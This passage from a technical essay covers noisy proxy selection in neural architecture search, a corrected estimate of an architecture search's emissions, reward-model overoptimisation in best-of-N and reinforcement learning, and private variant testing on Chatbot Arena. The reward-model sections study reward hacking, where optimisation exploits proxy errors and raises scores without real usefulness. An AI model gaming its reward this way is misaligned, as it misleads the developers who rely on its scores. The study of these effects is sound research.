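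Noise in full training also limits how well a low-compute proxy can appear to perform. Assuming normal distributions, a seed-to-seed τ of 0.48 means that even a perfect measure of a design's quality would have a τ of only about 0.62 with a single full training run. Training each design with several seeds would therefore give a fairer test of a proxy.

*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared how designs ranked after short and longer training. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.904 for 20 random designs and 0.734 for 20 designs from a trained controller. The samples are small, but a drop is expected because a controller that avoids bad designs produces designs that are closer in quality. A high correlation across random designs can therefore overstate how well scores after short training identify the best design.

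Shared weights did worse in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020). The rankings they produced correlated with the true ones, but the top-ranked design was about 15th to 19th best in the true ranking.

### Comparisons with random designs

If a search method is good at choosing designs, it should beat random choice from the same search space. Earlier papers had tested this weakly, with random searches of 1, 8 or 24 designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS used. Their early-stopping version trained every design for one epoch, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated this up to 300 epochs. It tried over 300 designs on Penn Treebank in 2 GPU-days and over 700 on CIFAR-10 in 9 GPU-days. A second version trained shared weights on random designs, then used those weights to score thousands more designs.

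| Method | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | CIFAR-10, average test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random search | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| The same, repeated with new seeds | 56.5 | 2.86–3.00 |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |

Early stopping alone closed about four fifths of the gap between the earlier random search and DARTS on Penn Treebank, and about half on CIFAR-10. The weak baselines had made DARTS look better than it was, much as untuned baselines do for new optimisers. DARTS still did slightly better than random search with early stopping. Random search with shared weights set a record for architecture search on Penn Treebank, but only in the better of two runs, and the average of the two was no better than DARTS.

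In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) examined three search methods, DARTS, ENAS and NAO. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, experts had engineered all three search spaces so well that any randomly selected design performed very well. Yu's team recommended random search with early stopping, averaged over several seeds, as a baseline.

For each of eight search methods and five image data sets, Yang and colleagues trained eight designs that the method had found and eight drawn at random from its search space, all with the method's own training recipe. The searched designs had a higher average accuracy in 27 of the 40 comparisons, but the mean relative improvement was only 0.14%. They did better in seven of eight comparisons on CIFAR-10, the data set on which developers had tuned the methods, and in 20 of 32 on the other four.

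The training recipe mattered more than the search method. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from any search method was 0.69 points, while switching from the simplest recipe to the most elaborate one improved the same random designs by over 3 points. With the elaborate recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record. Replacing the DARTS operations with a deliberately worse set lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the recipe and the hand-designed structure that all the candidates shared.

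The search methods did have some effect. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space and found a mean accuracy of 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. A change of seed shifted accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which implies that about three quarters of the variance came from differences between the designs. The best design was 0.53 points above the mean, so its true advantage was probably about 0.4 points. DARTS gained about 0.3 points on average. But training 214 designs takes about 320 GPU-days at the rate implied by Li and Talwalkar's figures, compared with about one GPU-day for a DARTS search. On this evidence, the main benefit of DARTS was that it found a fairly good design with little compute.

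Other comparisons favour search more strongly. *NAS-FAS* (2020), which searched for networks to detect faked faces, found that a method related to DARTS beat random sampling in all four search spaces tested. The NASNet paper reports that its controller's best design was over 1 point better than the best from an equally large random search. But that comparison used validation accuracy after 20 epochs, which the controller was trained to maximise, so it may overstate the advantage after full training.

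### The estimate of five cars' emissions

The cheap scores also caused a famous mistake about the cost of architecture search. Google researchers had used it to find the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer architecture that language models use. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated what the search would emit on common GPUs in an average American data centre. Without energy measurements, they had to multiply published figures:

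1. The search ran for 979 million training steps in total.
2. A large Transformer had taken 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. At that speed, the search would take 274,120 hours.
3. The eight GPUs and their host computer drew about 1,515 watts, and cooling and other overheads multiplied this by 1.58. The total was 656,347 kilowatt-hours.
4. American electricity caused 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which gave 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

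This is about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

The running time was wrong. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a group that included the people who ran the search, explained that it had trained a smaller Transformer on an eighth as much data per step. They then replaced the hypothetical GPUs and data centre with the ones Google had used:

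| Correction | Estimate divided by | Tonnes remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 |
| Smaller network, with less time per step | 2.3 | 122 |
| Smaller batches, which need one GPU instead of eight | 8 | 15.2 |
| Google's TPU v2 chips instead of P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Data-centre overhead of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The search ran in Georgia, where electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the American average, so the location made almost no difference to the estimate. Patterson and colleagues call the original estimate 88 times too high, but only a factor of 18.7 corrects a mistake about the search. The remaining factor of 4.7 reflects Google's efficient equipment, which Strubell and colleagues had not set out to model. With only the mistake corrected, the estimate for an average data centre is 15.2 tonnes.

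The original paper contained a clue to the error, because it also gave the search time as 32,623 hours on one TPU, which is close to the true figure. Compared with the paper's figure of 274,120 hours on eight GPUs, this implies that one TPU did the work of 67 GPUs. Patterson and colleagues put the real ratio at about 3.6. Strubell's team had based the TPU figure on the small network and the GPU figure on the large one. They calculated emissions only for the GPUs, because the TPU's power consumption was not public. Patterson and colleagues accept that the details needed for a correct estimate were scattered through the paper on the search.

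If an estimate is the product of five factors and each may be wrong by a factor of two, the result can be wrong by a factor of 32. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of about five would be more typical. Here the errors, by factors of 2.3 and 8, could not cancel because both came from the false assumption that the search trained full-sized models. A smaller error in the opposite direction came from the power figure. Strubell's team had assumed 189 watts per GPU, whereas Patterson's team measured an average of 271 with the surrounding equipment included. Using the measured figure would raise the 15.2 tonnes to about 22. Patterson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure energy use during the work and publish it, since outsiders can easily miss a detail such as a small proxy task.

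In *Misinformation by Omission*, co-written with Strubell, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) trace how the figure spread from a tweet to the press, misread as the emissions from training any AI model. The 2019 paper's estimates for training a single model started at 26 pounds of CO2 equivalent. Of 100 news articles they examined on ChatGPT's energy use, 9% still repeated the claim about five cars. By then, however, training a large language model often did emit more than the disputed estimate. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times as much.

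### Whether reuse repays the search

Defenders of architecture search object to attributing all of a search's emissions to one model. Patterson and colleagues compare the search to using a supercomputer to design a more efficient light bulb, which the maker does once before producing millions of bulbs. They report that the Evolved Transformer matches the ordinary Transformer's accuracy in translation with 25% less energy. They calculate that using it in Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search produced.

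The saving depends on what Meena would have emitted with an ordinary Transformer. If the 25% figure for translation also applied to Meena, the saving would be about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions. Small models each save much less. On Google's chips, the Evolved Transformer saved about 10 kilowatt-hours per translation model, so it would take about 750 such models to offset the 7,500 kilowatt-hours the search used.

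Some other searches produced designs that many people reused. Patterson and colleagues report that GitHub users had copied implementations of EfficientNet and EfficientDet, two families of image networks found by architecture search, more than 4,000 times. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) cites a later search that found Primer, which matched the original Transformer's quality and ran 4.2 times as fast. These cases show that a search can justify the compute it uses, but supporters picked them because they succeeded, and a fair account would also include the searches whose designs nobody adopted.

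### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems often have a language model propose the designs, and they train far fewer of them. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) searched for spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells. In each round, it called a language model more than 2,000 times and trained at most 16 of the resulting designs, for a total of 151 at about 21 GPU-hours each. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) spent $988 on its main runs for 17 tasks, including $220 on the language model. The remaining $768 bought about 9,500 GPU-hours on older GPUs, which it rented in sets of eight at $0.649 an hour per set.

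| Search | Designs trained | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 12,800 | 22,400 GPU-days |
| NASNet, 2017 | 20,000 | 2,000 GPU-days |
| Evolved Transformer, 2018 | 15,000 | 1,360 TPU-days |
| Spiking networks, 2026 | 151 | 132 GPU-days |
| *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, 2026 | Varied by task | About 23 GPU-days per task |

The spiking-network search used about 170 times fewer GPU-days than the 2016 search, mostly because it trained 85 times fewer designs, though the chips and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. The spiking-network total excludes the language model and the training of the starting designs, and the $988 total excludes repeated runs and side experiments.

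Architecture searches still commonly use scores that take little compute. *LLMForge* (2026), which designs small language models together with the chips that run them, trains candidates for 20,000 steps on a small text collection. It then trains selected finalists for 100,000 steps on a larger one.

Researchers still have to decide how to divide a budget between more designs and longer training. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) divided 20 GPU-hours in four ways, looking each time for the smallest language model with a prediction error below 2.0 bits per byte:

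| Training time per candidate | Candidates | Parameters of the winner | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.99 |
| 40 minutes | 30 | 3,194,960 | 1.20 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11,542,672 | 1.06 |
| 100 minutes | 12 | 7,864,464 | 1.15 |

The search with the most candidates easily did best on the stated goal, with a model that only just met the limit. The longer runs found larger models that predicted text much better, but this did not count towards the goal. Each setting was searched only once, so these results can't establish the best division between more candidates and longer runs, and *Auto-Research Arena* does not claim that they do.

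## Picking answers with a learned reward model

The candidates in a search can also be a language model's answers to a single question. Accuracy on a validation set is no help in choosing between two drafts of a letter, so developers train a *reward model* to score them. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

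1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% preference, and a lead of two points to 88%.

Developers optimise against a reward model in two main ways. With best-of-N, the user sees only the highest-scoring of N answers. The language model doesn't change, so it has to generate N answers to every question. With reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most of the computation then happens during training, and the model needs to generate only one answer per question.

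Researchers picking answers with a reward model have often seen true performance rise and then fall as the search gets longer, whereas the earlier cases gave little evidence that long searches usually make the winner worse.

### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true performance through a long search would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and to average 0 for the language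 model's ordinary answers.

They measured the strength of the optimisation by its KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimised answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Let u be an answer's position when all possible answers are ranked by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, while the best of N has the density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore the winner's average value of ln(N·u^(N−1)). Since the winner's average ln u is −1/N, this gives

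KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score after best-of-N followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, and at d = α/β the winner is no better than a random answer. They chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

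If α = 0.9 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 1.8, where KL is 3.24. Solving the KL formula for N gives about 68 answers.

| Answers (N) | KL | d | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 68 | 3.23 | 1.80 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.35 |

Picking from ten answers achieves 88% of the largest possible gain, and picking from a thousand does no better. If each answer takes one GPU-second, going from 68 answers to 60,000 increases the compute per question from about one GPU-minute to nearly 17 GPU-hours and loses more than half of the gain. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would not notice the loss.

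In the basic normal model, β would be close to zero. The expected maximum e(N) is about 1.3 times d for any N from 10 to 60,000, so a gain proportional to e(N) would be nearly linear in d. Ordinary noise therefore can't explain the downward bend. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection favours answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing them. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. Developers often penalise KL to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping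 earlier, although this may depend on the training settings.

Some later methods train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements serve as the gold score. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall of the gold score is better established than its exact formula.

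### How the proxy's size and data move the peak

As the proxy model grew, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. Because N grows exponentially with KL, small changes in β greatly change the best number of answers. In the example, halving β doubles the peak gain to 1.62 and moves the peak from 68 answers to about 1.2 million, so few developers would have enough compute to over-optimise against such a proxy.

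More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a difference, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. The size of the language model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

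Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study the effect of the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score each one reached when picking from up to 8,192 answers per question. This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

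They also derived a ceiling on the gain. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no method that learns from M comparisons can beat a random answer by more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

on average, where K is the KL allowed and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so the gain can't exceed that of the best relevant answer among those 2M. With p = 1 and no limit on KL, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow with ln M, and since K is roughly ln N − 1, N can grow about in proportion to M.

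The measurements are better evidence that growth is very slow than that it follows √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M), with R² values of 0.990 and 0.992. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest data set covered only two prompts. The results therefore combine the effects of having more comparisons and more varied ones.

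### What a gold model cannot show

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example that shows both over-optimisation and the limits of the method. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy model chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 100 to 1,000 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a high proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. When it chose from 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer highest of the three, although most people would prefer "A sponge".

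The gold-model curves therefore measure the loss from the proxy's imperfect imitation of the gold model, but not any loss from differences between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation and note that human labels have a similar problem, since labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. For real users, the peak might come earlier than the curves suggest. The proxies and the gold model also shared an architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, which the experiment would count as successes. Votes by real users, like those that rank released chatbots, are closer to the true objective, but nobody could collect them for every answer in a best-of-60,000 search.

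The gold model also always preferred the answer it scored higher, whereas people are less consistent. This simplification seems to matter less. When Aouad and colleagues added random disagreement that reversed about a third of the labels, the peak still grew with data in much the same way.

### When true reward has to fall

Suppose that answers are either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and that the proxy score is this value plus an independent error. A score of 6 then comes from either a good answer with an error of 5 or a bad answer with an error of 6. The rarer an error of 6 is compared with an error of 5, the stronger the evidence that the answer is good. The table shows how many times more likely a good answer is than a bad one to receive a given score, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

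| Error distribution | Score of 3 | Score of 6 | Score of 10 | True reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 245 | 13,360 | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Returns to the average |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved the results in the last column for bounded rewards. Student's t is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. An extreme score then mostly reflects an extreme error and carries almost no information about the answer. If selection helps at first, true reward must peak at some N and then fall back towards the level of a random answer.

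Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. With the t-distributed error from the table, a model that learns to write answers with an error above 1,000 once in every thousand attempts raises its average score by about 1.5. The KL is only 0.013, far below the 0.19 of best-of-2. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, the same rise would take a KL of at least 0.375. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and being no more useful than before. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without limit, provided that the value of an answer has no upper bound.

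Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but found none useful to an optimiser. Writing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Two models are a small sample, and a more powerful search might find inputs with more extreme scores.

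If the errors are light-tailed, something else must have caused the decline in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is that errors depend on answer quality. Gui and colleagues show that this can cause a decline even when errors are normally distributed. If bad answers have more variable errors than good ones, the highest scores eventually go to bad answers as N grows, and best-of-N does worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where this happened, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

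A reward model's overall accuracy can fail to reveal faults that matter for best-of-N, which depends on the very top of the ranking. At N = 10, about one winner in ten comes from the top 1% of scores, but at N = 64 nearly half do. A fault confined to that 1% would barely affect average accuracy.

### Tests with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a correct solution or a set of tests can provide the true objective without a gold model. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers with scores in the top eighth were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions were all on the code-writing task, where selecting with Starling-7B or InternLM2-7B lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points. Nemotron-340B, a far larger reward model, lowered it by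 7.6 points. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share peaked when selecting from two answers and had fallen by 5.9 points at 32.

A pool of 32 answers is too small to show declines that begin only in larger pools, so Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with up to 256 answers per problem. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline.

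Much longer searches did reduce accuracy when the reward model was weak. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had the small language model Phi-3-Mini write up to 8,192 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single answer, for best-of-N and for their own more cautious method.

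| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the other three reward models, best-of-8,192 still beat a single answer, though a smaller N might have done as well with much less compute.

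### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues also proved bounds on the loss from best-of-N in terms of ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error over the language model's ordinary answers. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times likelier, so the mean squared error among winners can be as high as Nε², and a typical error as high as √N·ε. Drawing more answers also makes the search less likely to miss good ones, and the loss from missing them shrinks roughly as 1/N. The sum of the two losses is smallest when N is of order ε^(−2/3), which leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3). For some combinations of language model and reward model, no choice of N does better.

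Their pessimistic method can reduce the worst-case loss to order ε. It draws N answers and calculates a threshold λ from their scores. Each answer gets the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its score and β (unrelated to the β in Gao's curve) sets the degree of caution. The method then goes through the answers and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, stopping once it accepts one. Weight grows only linearly with the score, and β limits how much likelier any answer can become, so drawing more answers doesn't make the selection more extreme.

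For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the worst-case loss falls from about 0.05 to 0.01, while the number of answers rises from about 22 to 100. The practical benefit was smaller. In the GSM8K test, the method prevented the harm from the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two largest. Across the three tasks Huang and colleagues tried, many differences were not statistically significant, even though they used the best β for each setting.

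Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers alike. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. The penalty is a constant times the squared error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts less well on unusual answers, so their penalties are larger. Each answer needs two extra forward passes, which together take about as much compute as scoring it.

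The test used the OASST reward model and answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N at its peak | Best-of-512 | Best-of-512 with penalty | Best-of-512 by penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

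The last column shows the results of picking the most ordinary-looking answer without using the reward model. This worked better than the combination on two of the three benchmarks, so the reward model was making the selection worse there. The large gains may therefore be a poor guide to how much the penalty would add to a good reward model. The strength of the penalty also matters. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 answers was 72.5% with a weak penalty and 81.0% with a strong one.

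### Hedging and capping the number of answers

A developer who has true scores for a sample of answers can instead estimate where the peak is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the N at which the estimated benefit of more selection reaches zero. HedgeTune can also keep N fixed and tune λ in soft best-of-N, which picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λr). A λ of zero gives a random answer, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. It can also tune the average N in best-of-Poisson, where N is random. For uniformly distributed scores, best-of-Poisson comes within a KL of 0.007 of the most efficient way to reach a given average score.

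In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues altered the proxy so that, among the top 5% of answers, true reward fell as the proxy score rose. With about 50 or more answers, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. The method needs true scores in advance, from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every answer. Reducing N saves compute on every later question, whereas soft best-of-N still has to generate all N answers.

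HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve can't have more turns than the curve relating an answer's score rank to its average true reward. If true reward rises, falls and rises again with rank, it can do the same as N grows, and a search for the peak may stop at the wrong one.

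Gui and colleagues tested a cap on N in their 65 combinations. They used half of the data to decide whether each combination needed a cap and how low to set it, then measured the result on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six code cases. Soft best-of-N did about as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points. For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B on code, the best N was 1, so skipping the reward model would have produced more correct programs while generating one answer instead of 32.

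## Chatbot Arena and the private testing of model variants

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers from several universities launched in May 2023, collects human judgements directly instead of imitating them with a gold reward model. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. A public leaderboard ranks the models by these votes, which numbered about 3 million by spring 2025.

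A developer can test several versions of a new model on the Arena before release and publish only the one that scores best. This is best-of-N with whole language models as the candidates. The published version's rating may be high by chance or because voters do prefer it. Much of the dispute over private testing comes from confusing these two effects.

### From votes to ratings

The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, as reward models do, but gives a strength β to each language model instead of a score to each answer. Voters prefer model i to model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). The Arena estimates all the strengths together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most likely. It can therefore compare two models without their being paired in a vote, and a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues,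 2025) gives the published rating as 1000 + (400/ln 10)·β. On this scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%.

They also derive that, for evenly matched models, the standard error of β after n independent votes is 2/√n, or 347/√n rating points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. This calculation ignores ties and treats the opponents' ratings as known, so real errors are probably somewhat larger.

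### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. It examined 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about 2 million battles. Those records leave out private tests, so to find them the team ran a script that collected 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

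Based on which developer the models named in their responses, the team attributed 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. On the separate leaderboard for images, it found another 16 from Meta. These responses are only approximate evidence of a model's origin, and the team could not attribute 14 other models. It identified seven of Meta's 27 models no more than four times each, compared with 73 times for the most frequent one, so some of them may have received too few votes for a stable rating.

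Singh and colleagues then simulated the benefit of choosing among variants. With 20 variants, the best rating was about 50 points higher than a single submission's. A summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants, the claim that the Arena's operators criticised.

The team also tried the strategy on the real Arena in March 2025. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points each. If these were the usual 95% intervals, the gap was 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary for two copies of one model. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap was about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it was probably real. However, the paper describes these ratings as the extremes of the two versions'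 scores, which makes the gap look more significant than it is.

### How much of the gain is luck

LMArena, the organisation that ran the Arena, replied that private testing has very little effect on the accuracy of the ratings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this bonus falls to zero as new users vote. It argues that any substantial gain beyond that has to come from a better model. LMArena thinks it is good that the Arena helps developers find their best model, since users benefit too. It also objected that the gain Singh and colleagues simulated depended on a spread between variants that they had chosen arbitrarily.

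The table uses the standard error to check both sides. It applies the basic model of selection to 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, under three assumptions about how much the variants truly differ. All figures are in rating points.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Winner's rating above the average variant | Real advantage | Luck | Luck left after 2,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
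| 5 | 18.2 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

LMArena is right about how much luck adds to a score. Its estimate of 11 points is close to the figures for identical or very similar variants, and even 14 points would raise the expected win rate only from 50% to 52%. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for identical variants, but they use the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high for 50 candidates. Luck cannot explain a gain of 100 points from 10 variants, because each rating would need a standard error of about 65 points, which corresponds to fewer than 30 votes.

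When the variants differ more, the total gain grows but luck accounts for a smaller share of it. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 56 points for a standard deviation of 20 and call all of it bias. They correctly point out that it would remain even with unlimited votes, but that is because most of it is a real advantage with voters. Under the basic model, 91% of the winner's lead in this case is real.

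The inflation from choosing a lucky variant may fade more slowly than LMArena suggests in its reply. If the Arena combines old and new votes, the remaining inflation is proportional to the share of votes cast before the variant was chosen. After 2,000 new votes added to the original 3,000, 60% of the inflation would remain. Reducing it to a tenth would take 27,000 new votes. Counting only votes cast after the choice would remove it.

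The calculation can't show how much Meta's variants differed, because their ratings are private. It also can't show whether the competition was fair. In one simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family gets several private tests. The weaker family's published variant may deserve its place, since voters prefer it to the stronger family's only entry. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole family is better, as it would be with an optimiser that was tuned more than its competitors.

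The two sides' accounts of who had access to private testing are partly compatible. LMArena says that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that Cohere had tested none before their experiments, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

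### Tailoring a model to the voters

A developer can also use the Arena to learn what its voters like and train a model to suit them. The resulting advantage persists as new votes come in, because new voters tend to have the same preferences as earlier ones. How much the training helps other users depends on how well those preferences match their needs.

Access to the Arena's data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest share for a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was 3.4%. Testing private variants also gives a provider more data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

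LMArena disputed the related claim that open-source models made up only 8.8%, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises the paper's estimate to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve its users' experience.

To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested general knowledge with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

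| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

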